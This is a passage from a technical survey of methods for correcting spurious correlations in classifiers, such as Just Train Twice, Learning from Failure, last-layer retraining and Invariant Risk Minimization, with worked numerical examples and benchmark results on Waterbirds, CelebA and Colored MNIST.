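|---|---|---|
| REPAIR | Class labels and a chosen representation φ | Some that φ makes hard to classify |
| Class balancing | Class labels | Some from every class, and minority examples within them |
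| Group weights, group-balanced sampling or discarding | Class and group labels | Some from every group |
| Group DRO | Class and group labels | Some from every group, and enough to generalise |

If Waterbirds lacked its 240 minority images, none of these methods could correct the bias. The background would determine every label, so REPAIR's score would be 1 under any weights that kept both classes. Reducing every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images, and Group DRO would have no loss to compute for the missing groups.

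A group can also be present in the data but missing from the developer's list. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group whose omission from the list makes Group DRO unhelpful or risky. Either the ERM solution is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal Group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. In experiments on chest X-rays, they gave Group DRO only race or only gender and tested it on combinations of the two. Its worst-group accuracy was about 70%, still far above ERM's 41.7%.

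Group labels can matter more for choosing a model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged across the four datasets, fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, well below the 73.5% that ERM reached when its settings were chosen using group labels.

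## Using a deliberately biased model to correct another

Simplicity bias can help a developer find minority examples without group labels. A network that trains only briefly, or that can extract only simple features, tends to rely on the spurious correlation, so most of its errors fall on examples that break it. The developer can then train a second network with more weight on those examples. In the linear example with a 10% minority, the classifier's errors after one step were exactly the minority examples. After ten steps it classified every minority example correctly, so its errors could no longer identify them.

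This method works only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Otherwise the biased network relies on the core feature, and its errors occur on examples in which that feature is faint or the label is wrong.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a short algorithm in *Just Train Twice* (JTT):

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
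2. List the training examples it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network from scratch, multiplying the loss of each listed example by a factor λ.

The developer has to choose λ and the length of the first training run. If that run lasts too long, the network memorises the minority examples and they disappear from the list. Like any fixed weight, λ loses its effect without early stopping or a strong penalty.

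*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which JTT raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 81.1%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

### Errors with other causes

Li and colleagues object that a network's errors also reflect wrong labels and hard examples. To see how much this matters, suppose 10,000 images include 9,500 majority images, in which bird and background match, and 500 minority images, in which they do not. JTT lists the biased network's errors and counts each one 20 times. The last two columns give the share of the total weight for which each feature alone gives the right label:

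| Cause of the errors | Minority images listed | Majority images listed | Background right | Bird right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shortcut | 500 | 0 | 49% | 100% |
| Mostly hard majority images | 100 | 400 | 88% | 100% |
| The shortcut and 5% wrong labels | 475 | 475 | 32% | 66% |

In the first case, the list is perfect, and the background no longer helps predict the label. In the second, the biased network has memorised most of the minority, and the background still predicts the label almost as accurately as the original 95%.

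The third case is the most harmful. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" contradicts the background rule just as a real waterbird on land does, so half the listed images are mislabelled. Before the reweighting, the type of bird matched the label 95% of the time. Afterwards it matches for only 66% of the weight, while a rule that always predicts the opposite of what the background suggests matches for 68%.

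An ordinary network's errors can be a poor basis for reweighting images. Li and colleagues divided CelebA images by whether such a network had classified them correctly, then retrained its last layer with equal weight on the two parts. Worst-group accuracy fell from 47.2% to 44.4%.

### Learning from Failure

JTT sets each example's weight once, to one of two values. *Learning from Failure* (LfF), by Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), instead trains a biased network and a final network side by side and updates the example weights continuously.

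The biased network minimises a loss that favours examples it already predicts well. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, the loss is

(1 − p^γ)/γ.

As γ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary logarithmic loss. For larger γ, its gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^γ. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the network's score is nine times as large for an example with p = 0.1 as for one with p = 0.9. With γ = 0.7, it is only about twice as large, so the exceptions do less to correct the shortcut.

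The final network minimises the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by its *relative difficulty*,

W = L_B / (L_B + L_F),

where L_B and L_F are the ordinary losses of the biased and final networks on that example. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a minority image a probability of 5% and the final network gives it 50%. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a majority image with probabilities of 99% and 90%, the weight is 0.09. Wrong labels remain a problem, since a mislabelled majority image also has a high L_B.

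Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, could not reproduce LfF's published results on CelebA. The LfF paper sets γ to 0.7 and does not discuss how to tune it. At 0.7, the final network reached 86% accuracy on the rarest group but did badly on the others. The best value they found was 0.1, which makes the loss nearly the same as the ordinary one. Even then, LfF averaged 77.8% across the four groups, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

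LfF did much better when there were many shortcuts. In Shrestha and colleagues' Biased MNIST dataset, seven features, such as the digit's colour and the background texture, each matched the digit in 70% of the training images. On images without these correlations, LfF reached 56.6% accuracy and ordinary training 42.0%. Group DRO, which received labels for one of the seven features at a time, averaged 27.2%. When a dataset has too many spurious features to label, a method that infers them from training behaviour can have an advantage.

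### ReBias

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) introduces ReBias, which makes one network biased through its architecture instead of its training loss. This network can extract little except the expected shortcut. For a bias toward texture, it processes only small patches of an image and cannot combine them into an overall shape. The main network must then learn a representation statistically independent of the patch network's.

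To measure dependence, ReBias uses the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). For a batch of m images, let K_ij be the similarity of images i and j in the main network's representation, and L_ij their similarity in the patch network's. Subtracting the row and column averages from each table gives K̃ and L̃, and a basic estimate is

HSIC = Σ K̃_ij L̃_ij / (m − 1)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. The estimate is large when pairs that are similar in one representation also tend to be similar in the other. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value is zero only if the representations are independent. ReBias uses a version of the formula that corrects an error in small batches.

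Training alternates between two updates. The patch network learns to predict the labels while increasing its dependence on the main network, which helps it find any patch-based features the main network uses. The main network learns to predict the labels while reducing that dependence.

Full independence is impossible if both networks predict the labels well on biased data. Suppose half the images show waterbirds, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and the similarity between two images is 1 if they have the same feature value and 0 otherwise. If both networks encode only the background, HSIC is 0.25. If the main network encodes the bird instead, HSIC falls only to 0.20, because bird and background are correlated. The penalty therefore favours the bird only slightly, and pushing HSIC toward zero would make the main network less accurate.

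ReBias needs no group labels for training, but the developer has to know roughly what the shortcut is. In a medical scan, the signs of disease may be small local details, which a penalty on patch-based features could suppress.

### Training a diverse set of models

If the developer doesn't know which feature is the shortcut, one option is to learn several solutions and choose later. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers in parallel on the same data. Each minimises its own prediction loss, and an additional penalty for each pair of classifiers i and j grows with

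∇f_i(x) · ∇f_j(x),

where ∇f_i(x) lists how much classifier i's score changes when each input feature changes. For a linear classifier, this list is simply its weights. Two classifiers that both have a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 3 have a product of 10. If one uses only the core feature and the other only the spurious one, the product is zero.

The researchers tested this on images made of four small pictures, any of which could identify the class, extending Shah and colleagues' dataset of digits joined to photographs. Ordinary training from different random starting weights kept producing classifiers that relied on the digit, while training with the penalty produced classifiers that used the other pictures.

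The method does not determine which classifier to use. All the classifiers may do equally well on data like the training set, so choosing between them requires images in which the correlation does not hold, or a person who can inspect what each classifier uses.

### Choosing a small training set

More recent methods try to separate minority examples from other difficult ones. Fazla and Hashemi use a biased network to choose a small subset of the training data:

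1. Train the biased network for a tenth of the usual number of passes. After each pass, weight every example by e^(−loss/median loss), so that examples it already predicts well count for more.
2. Freeze it and train a core network, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the core network's scores. If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the combined loss starts near 0.01 and there is little left to learn. At 5%, it starts near 3.0.
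3. Average each example's loss over the course of training, separately for the two networks. A high average in the biased network suggests a minority example, and a high average in the core network suggests a hard core feature.
4. Cluster the examples into two sets by their losses in the biased network. Draw from the high-loss set first, then fill any remaining places with low-loss examples of varying core difficulty.
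5. Train an ordinary network on the selected examples.

The average losses are a proxy for a *memorisation score*, which measures how much a network's success on an example depends on having trained on it. Computing the score directly would require retraining the network without each example in turn.

With 10% of the training data, worst-group accuracy rose on all four benchmarks:

| Dataset | Shortcut | All data | Selected 10% |
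|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Indoors or outdoors | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | Background | 66.0% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, selecting 10% at random gave only 62.2%. Using group labels to include the minority gave 92.7%, so the biased network's losses were almost as useful as the labels. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

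### Consensus across several representations

CHORD, a method by Li and colleagues, addresses ambiguous errors by combining evidence from several networks. It starts from an ordinary network with a frozen encoder and adds other representations of the same images from encoders such as DINO and CLIP. In each representation, it divides every class into images closest to the average of their own class and outliers closer to the average of another class.

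An outlier could be a minority example, a mislabelled image or an unusual bird. CHORD therefore tests each division in the original network's representation. It learns to shrink the features that differ between the two parts of a class, then checks which outliers move back to their own class. If shrinking the features that record the background brings a waterbird on land back to the other waterbirds, the background probably displaced it. CHORD gives the images that pass this test extra weight when it trains a new last layer.

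Its worst-group accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier method without group labels, Evidential Alignment, on all four standard benchmarks:

| Dataset | ERM | Evidential Alignment | CHORD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
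| Average | 61.3% | 82.8% | 84.5% | 82.0% |

The additional representations contributed information. On CelebA, CHORD reached 84.3% with only the original representation, and 75.3% when random divisions replaced those from all six pretrained encoders. Using the test with the error-based division also raised worst-group accuracy from the 44.4% reported above to 82.3%.

On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%. Its worst-group accuracy was about three points below Group DRO's.

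### Group labels in model selection

Most methods of this kind avoid group labels during training but use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In Fazla and Hashemi's comparison, LfF and JTT used group labels on the validation data. The two methods that used no group labels reached 77.2% and 76.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for JTT.

Experiments by Idrissi and colleagues showed that worst-group accuracy can fall sharply without this information. Shrestha and colleagues tested the same weakness by varying each group's weight in the validation score. On CelebA, the accuracy of the chosen LfF model varied widely, both for blond men and for the other groups.

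A newer method, *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes more use of such labels. The paper accurately describes the method as working without training-group labels, and it divides the training data into inferred environments. But it uses group-labelled validation data to fit the final classifier, tune its penalty and choose among saved encoders, so a developer without any group labels could not follow the procedure. Among methods with the same access to labels, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%.

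Specialists disagree about whether CNC, a contrastive method, used group labels. Fazla and Hashemi list it as using them for validation, while Li and colleagues list it as using none.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Published rankings may not be a reliable guide for a developer who cannot compare methods on group-labelled data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that rankings from different benchmarks often conflict. In published results, Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

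Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a useful benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they calculate

K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ERM model)],

where the reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training. A high K means that reducing the influence of the spurious feature helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The correlation therefore seems to cause much of the difficulty in the first two but little of it in NICO++, which helps explain the conflicting rankings. ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects and backgrounds, failed all three tests, and MultiNLI failed the third.

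They recommend choosing a method that did well on the valid benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, this strategy was the best of the three tested or tied for best. The gains were mostly small, and on MetaShift it gave 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The strategy also needs group labels to train the reweighted model and to identify the worst group. The most consistent methods in their experiments included plain reweighting, resampling and Group DRO, all chosen by worst-group validation accuracy.

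### Scarce data and strong correlations

Standard benchmarks usually provide many more minority examples for validation than a small medical dataset would. Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under harder conditions. Eight of their nine datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The correlation in these was so strong that each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

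Choosing a model from two images per group is close to guesswork. Suppose one model classifies 60% of a minority group correctly and another 80%. On two random images, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time. Delzer and Bender found that some methods did better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones, a sign of this unreliability.

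Their most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, also uses a biased model's mistakes, though they did not test LfF, JTT or ReBias. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the biased network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed. If the network now predicts "landbird" because the water has turned into forest, the teacher keeps the label "waterbird", and the altered image becomes a new minority example.

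This method had the highest accuracy averaged over groups on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two more. On synthetic squares, where the task was to judge a square's brightness and the background's brightness was the shortcut, it raised this average from 51.1% to 94.5%. Group DRO reached 61.3%. Deep Feature Reweighting reached 52.1%, but it had to reuse training images instead of the separate data it normally needs. On one version of a dataset of tissue samples from two hospitals, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation brought no improvement, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

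The method needs no group labels, and in earlier work it corrected models even when the minority groups had no examples, because it creates the missing ones. But the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data. In practice, a human expert would have to judge the altered images.

Delzer and Bender also tried to infer group labels by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In one case, the clusters reflected a black bar on a few tissue images instead of the difference in colour between the hospitals. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand, already knowing what they were looking for.

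### What remains of the claim to need no group labels

These methods do remove the need to label the training set, which is often the largest part of the work. They differ in what they require instead:

| Method | Group labels for choosing the model | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| JTT and LfF | Usually | The shortcut must be easier than the core feature |
| ProME | Yes | Group labels also help fit the final classifier |
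| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | No | Training settings from earlier studies |
| CHORD | No | A separate validation set and, in the main experiments, pretrained encoders |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | No | A teacher who can judge altered images |

The two 2026 methods that use no group labels for training or model selection provide the strongest support for the full claim. Fazla and Hashemi did not tune the network's settings or stop training early, but they took the settings from studies that may have used group labels to tune them.

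CHORD divides and reweights the validation images, not the training images. In Waterbirds, the validation images show each type of bird equally often on land and water, so even unlabelled, they provide far more minority examples than the training set does. This advantage cannot explain the result on CelebA, whose validation and training sets have similar proportions. When Li and colleagues swapped the roles of hair colour and gender in CelebA without changing any settings, worst-group accuracy still rose from 87.2% to 96.0%.

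A developer can therefore sometimes correct a shortcut without group labels, but confirming that the correction worked on a new dataset still requires test images that break the correlation and someone who can recognise them.

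## Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird may still encode the bird's features. If so, a developer can correct the mistake by retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this often works. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, then tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any minority images, removing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

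The network's score for a full image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the encoder processes the two almost separately and the last layer adds them up.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this finding into a method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set.
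2. Freeze the encoder and compute the representation of every example in a held-out set with group labels.
3. Keep the smallest group whole, draw equally many examples from each of the others, and rescale each feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. Fit a new linear classifier, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

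On Waterbirds, many different weightings of the features fit the balanced set equally well, because the set has about 500 images and the representation has 2,048 features. The penalty helps to choose among these weightings. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
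| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO, although it needs group labels only for the held-out set. The encoder must not have trained on that set. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead retrained the last layer on balanced images from the encoder's training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%, because the encoder represents minority images it has trained on differently from new ones. Accuracy rose to 89.0% when they left the minority group out of the encoder's training and used it only for the last layer.

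LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining helps even when the held-out set is as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected *neural collapse*, in which training squeezes the representations of each class onto their average. New examples would not be squeezed this way, so retraining the last layer on them might produce a better boundary. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time on four benchmarks.

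The balance of the held-out set explained the results much better. Retraining did no better than ERM when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but did much better when the held-out set was more balanced. Some variants of the method balance only the classes, or give more weight to examples that the ERM network predicts badly. Hill and colleagues found that these variants work mainly because they also make the groups more balanced.

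### What pretraining contributes

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare encoders. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6%. After DFR retrained the last layer of both networks, ERM had 91.1% and Group DRO 90.0%. Group DRO had therefore improved the last layer far more than the encoder, and the results on other datasets were similar.

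Much of these encoders' ability to recognize birds comes from pretraining. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The larger ImageNet has classes for many of the Waterbirds species, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

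Without pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. So an encoder can learn a core feature from scratch if it has enough data.

How well retraining works also depends on the strength of the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues extended Shah and colleagues' experiment by joining digits to three kinds of harder image and training networks from scratch. When the digit always matched the label, the ERM networks again relied on the digit alone. A new last layer recovered high accuracy if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. For clothing, an encoder trained on the digits alone did about as well, so the recovered features may have been general-purpose. When the digit matched the label at most 99% of the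 time, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three kinds of image.

### Separate and mixed features

A small example shows how retraining the last layer can correct a network's errors. Let c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let b be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Suppose the representation is the pair (c, b), and the last layer computes c + 2b. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In a balanced set, b carries no information about the label, so a last layer retrained on such a set gives b a weight of zero and classifies all four groups correctly.

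Now suppose the encoder produces only the single number h = c + 2b:

| Image | c | b | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 |

A linear classifier can only choose a cut-off for h and decide which side to call "waterbird". The two kinds of bird alternate along the line, so every cut-off misclassifies at least one entire group, however balanced the data. A nonlinear classifier could separate the four values. But if h were c + b, both minority groups would have the value 0, and no classifier could tell them apart.

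A second mixed feature can solve the problem. If the encoder produces both c + 2b and c − 2b, adding them cancels b and leaves 2c. Mixed features therefore prevent a repair only if no weighted sum of them cancels the background, or if the balanced set is too small for retraining to find a sum that does.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* describes mixed features in a network that classifies skin lesions. In the training images, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group.

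DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from maps of the regions that activate each feature. The maps may be inaccurate, and they do not show whether other features cancel the response to the patch.

### Selecting features before pooling

In a convolutional network, mixing can happen just before the last layer. Each feature starts as a map with one value for each position in the image, and *global average pooling* replaces the map with its average. If a map has three positions, with the value c at the first and b at the other two, its average is (c + 2b)/3, which is the same mixture as before. A weighted average with all its weight on the first position would give c.

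In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) use this idea to extend DFR. After ERM training, they replace the pooling step with an attention module that gives each position its own weight. The module computes these weights from each image because objects appear in different places. They then train the module and a new last layer on balanced data, keeping the convolutional layers frozen.

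They tested the method on digits joined to photographs, where the photograph was the core feature. Like Shah and colleagues, they swapped one half at a time between images and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change under ERM, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after attention reweighting. In a network trained without the spurious correlation, it accounted for 95.6%. Extending DFR to the final convolutional layer gave only 85.7%, although this meant retraining more parameters than the attention module has.

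The gains in accuracy were smaller. On six datasets, with networks trained from scratch, attention reweighting was 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points more accurate than DFR on minority examples. On the joined images, minority accuracy rose from 75.6% to 79.0%. The network hardly used the digit any more, so most of the remaining errors probably came from misrecognising the photographs. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, attention reweighting did no better than DFR.

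Information about the core feature can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted a new classifier to features selected from all layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks.

### Whitening the representation

Even when the features are separate, a new classifier may prefer the spurious one because it varies more. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this preference to the usual penalty on squared weights. They describe the representation by uncorrelated directions. If λ_k is the variance along direction k, and v_k is the change in the score when the input moves one standard deviation along it, the penalty is proportional to

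Σ v_k² / λ_k.

If the background direction has a variance of 9 and the bird direction a variance of 1, the bird direction needs a squared weight nine times as large to have the same typical effect on the score. *Whitening* rescales the representation so that every direction has a variance of 1, and both directions then need the same squared weight.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear probe by 13.5 percentage points without group labels. Rescaling each feature separately, as DFR does, gave lower accuracy than no rescaling. Separate rescaling ignores correlations between features. If 100 features all encode the background, each can have a variance of 1 while the direction they share has a variance of 100.

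Adding whitening to DFR also helped on Waterbirds, but it made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The method works only if the features with high variance are the spurious ones, which may not be true of the negation words in MultiNLI. Whitening can also magnify directions that are mostly noise, especially when there are about as many features as examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before rescaling.

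### Loss weights for small retraining sets

A developer with few examples of one kind may prefer to weight the loss rather than discard examples of other kinds. Weights lose their effect when a network fits every training example, but they can still matter when only the last layer is retrained, because that layer often cannot fit all the retraining data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large the weights should be in that case. Their theory covers squared error and two classes whose representations are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction.

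The usual weight for the rare class is the ratio of the class sizes. For n₁ common examples, n₂ rare ones and d dimensions, the weight that makes the two error rates equal simplifies to

(n₁ − d/2) / (n₂ − d/2).

With 400 common and 100 rare examples, the usual weight is 4. If the representation has d = 100 dimensions, the formula gives 350/50 = 7. The required weight grows without limit as d approaches 200, and beyond that point no weight can make the error rates equal. The developer therefore needs more than one rare example for every two dimensions.

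The theory also predicts a lower error rate from weighting than from discarding. If each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between the two means, the weight of 7 gives an error rate of about 5.5% in both classes. Discarding 300 common examples gives about 9.1%.

Real representations often use few of their dimensions. In a ResNet-34 trained to recognise straight hair in CelebA, three directions contained 99% of the variance, so Stromberg and colleagues set d to 3. With only 20 retraining examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight greatly improved accuracy on the worse class. However, counting dimensions by variance could miss a core feature that varies little. The experiments also balanced only classes, not combinations of label and spurious feature.

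### Locating the failure

A developer can find out which part of a network is at fault by changing one part at a time and testing each version on new, balanced images:

| Change | Result | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a new last layer to balanced held-out data | Worst-group accuracy comes close to that of a network trained on balanced data | The old last layer |
| Add balanced examples, or whiten the representation | Accuracy rises further | Too little data to find the right weights |
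| Fit a classifier to earlier layers, or to the maps before pooling | Accuracy rises further | The last stages of the encoder |
| Use an encoder with better pretraining or more training data | Only this change helps | An encoder that never learned the core feature well |

The network trained from scratch on CelebA mostly needed a new last layer, while the one trained from scratch on Waterbirds needed a better encoder. A shortcut could leave a network with a weak encoder if it slowed the learning of the core feature as severely as in the XOR theorem.

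The developer should also run the first test on the encoder as it was before training on the task, because a probe can detect features that the encoder already had.

Both the last layer and the features it receives can contribute to the bias. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on photographs repainted to remove their original textures. This raised the network's share of shape answers in the cue-conflict test from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the repainted photographs raised the share to 81.4%.

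## Learning features that hold across environments

Deep Feature Reweighting needs a balanced set of examples with group labels. If a dataset comes from several environments, a developer may be able to use the environments instead, because the strength of a spurious correlation often varies between them. Suppose 90% of the waterbirds at a coastal reserve have water behind them, but only 80% of those at a zoo do. The background predicts the label well in both places, but the difference is a sign that it may fail in a third place.

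Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this clue into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that developers usually lose the clue by shuffling examples from all sources together, after which ERM uses any correlation that holds on average. Group DRO with environments as its groups can also rely on spurious features. Under mild conditions, its solution also minimises some weighted average of the environments' losses, and a spurious feature can lower that average.

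### One classifier for every environment

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. If φ is the encoder, w the classifier on top of it and L_e the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

min over φ and w of Σ L_e(w∘φ), where w must also minimise L_e(w∘φ) in each environment separately.

With squared or logistic loss, the best classifier depends only on the average label at each value of the representation. The condition therefore requires each value of φ to have the same average label in every environment where it occurs. A representation of the background fails this condition if water indicates a waterbird more reliably at the reserve than at the zoo. A representation that is the same for every image meets the condition but is useless, so IRM also minimises the loss.

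The standard test of the method is Colored MNIST, which Pezeshki and colleagues later used to test spectral decoupling. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the recorded label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test. Colour can be the better predictor in training because it follows the recorded label, including the errors, as *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes.

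In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced this task to two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1 like the label. With squared error, the best prediction based on colour alone is 0.8 times the colour number in one training environment and 0.6 times in the other. The best prediction based on shape alone is 0.5 times the shape number in both, so only shape meets IRM's condition.

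ERM on the pooled data uses both features but follows colour whenever they disagree. In the test environment it is wrong 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.985. IRM's solution uses shape alone and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. Scoring every image zero would give a loss of 0.5.

### Turning the principle into a penalty

Checking IRM's condition directly takes a lot of computation, because every change to the encoder means finding the best classifier again in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show why a simpler method, penalising the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, fails. If the encoder multiplies the spurious feature by a small number c, the best classifier can undo this by multiplying it by 1/c. The distance then grows without limit as c approaches zero and disappears only when c is exactly zero, so gradient descent cannot find the minimum.

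They therefore measure how steeply the loss changes as the classifier changes, since this slope is zero at the best classifier. Doubling the representation and halving the classifier leaves the predictions unchanged, so the classifier can stay fixed during training. For linear classifiers, the single number 1 is enough. The encoder then outputs the score itself, and training minimises

Σ [L_e(φ) + λ (slope of L_e(w × φ) at w = 1)²],

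where the sum runs over the training environments and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero in an environment if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there.

If the loss for one example is half the squared error, the slope is the average of φ² minus the average of φy. For two simple rules on Colored MNIST, this gives:

| Score | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Slopes | Loss at test |
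|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.07 and 0.07 | 1.305 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0.375 |

The colour rule's total training loss is lower by 0.24, and its squared slopes sum to only 0.0098. The shape rule therefore has the lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 24. Developers have to choose λ without knowing how strongly each feature's reliability varies.

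The original IRM experiments used small fully connected networks. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that ERM did well in the training environments but worse than chance in testing, because it classified mainly by colour. IRM relied less on colour, and was less accurate in training but more accurate in testing. These experiments went beyond IRM's main theoretical guarantee, which *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes covers only linear representations and linear classifiers and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

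### Equal losses and matched features

Two other families of methods also compare environments, but they require a different quantity to stay constant. *Risk extrapolation* (REx) requires equal losses, and its usual penalty is the variance of L_e across environments (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025, *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*). On Colored MNIST, this penalty also favours shape, which has equal losses, over colour, which has losses of 0.185 and 0.325.

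The two penalties disagree when some environments are noisier than others. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause x₁ affects an outcome y, which in turn affects a third variable x₂:

x₁ = noise with variance σ², y = x₁ + noise with variance σ², x₂ = y + noise with variance 1.

The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Predicting y from x₁ gives average squared errors of 10 and 20, while predicting it from x₂ gives an error of 1 in both. REx would therefore choose x₂, even though this prediction fails if an intervention changes x₂ without changing y. IRM's condition favours x₁, because the best multiplier for x₁ is 1 in both environments, while the one for x₂ changes from 0.952 to 0.976.

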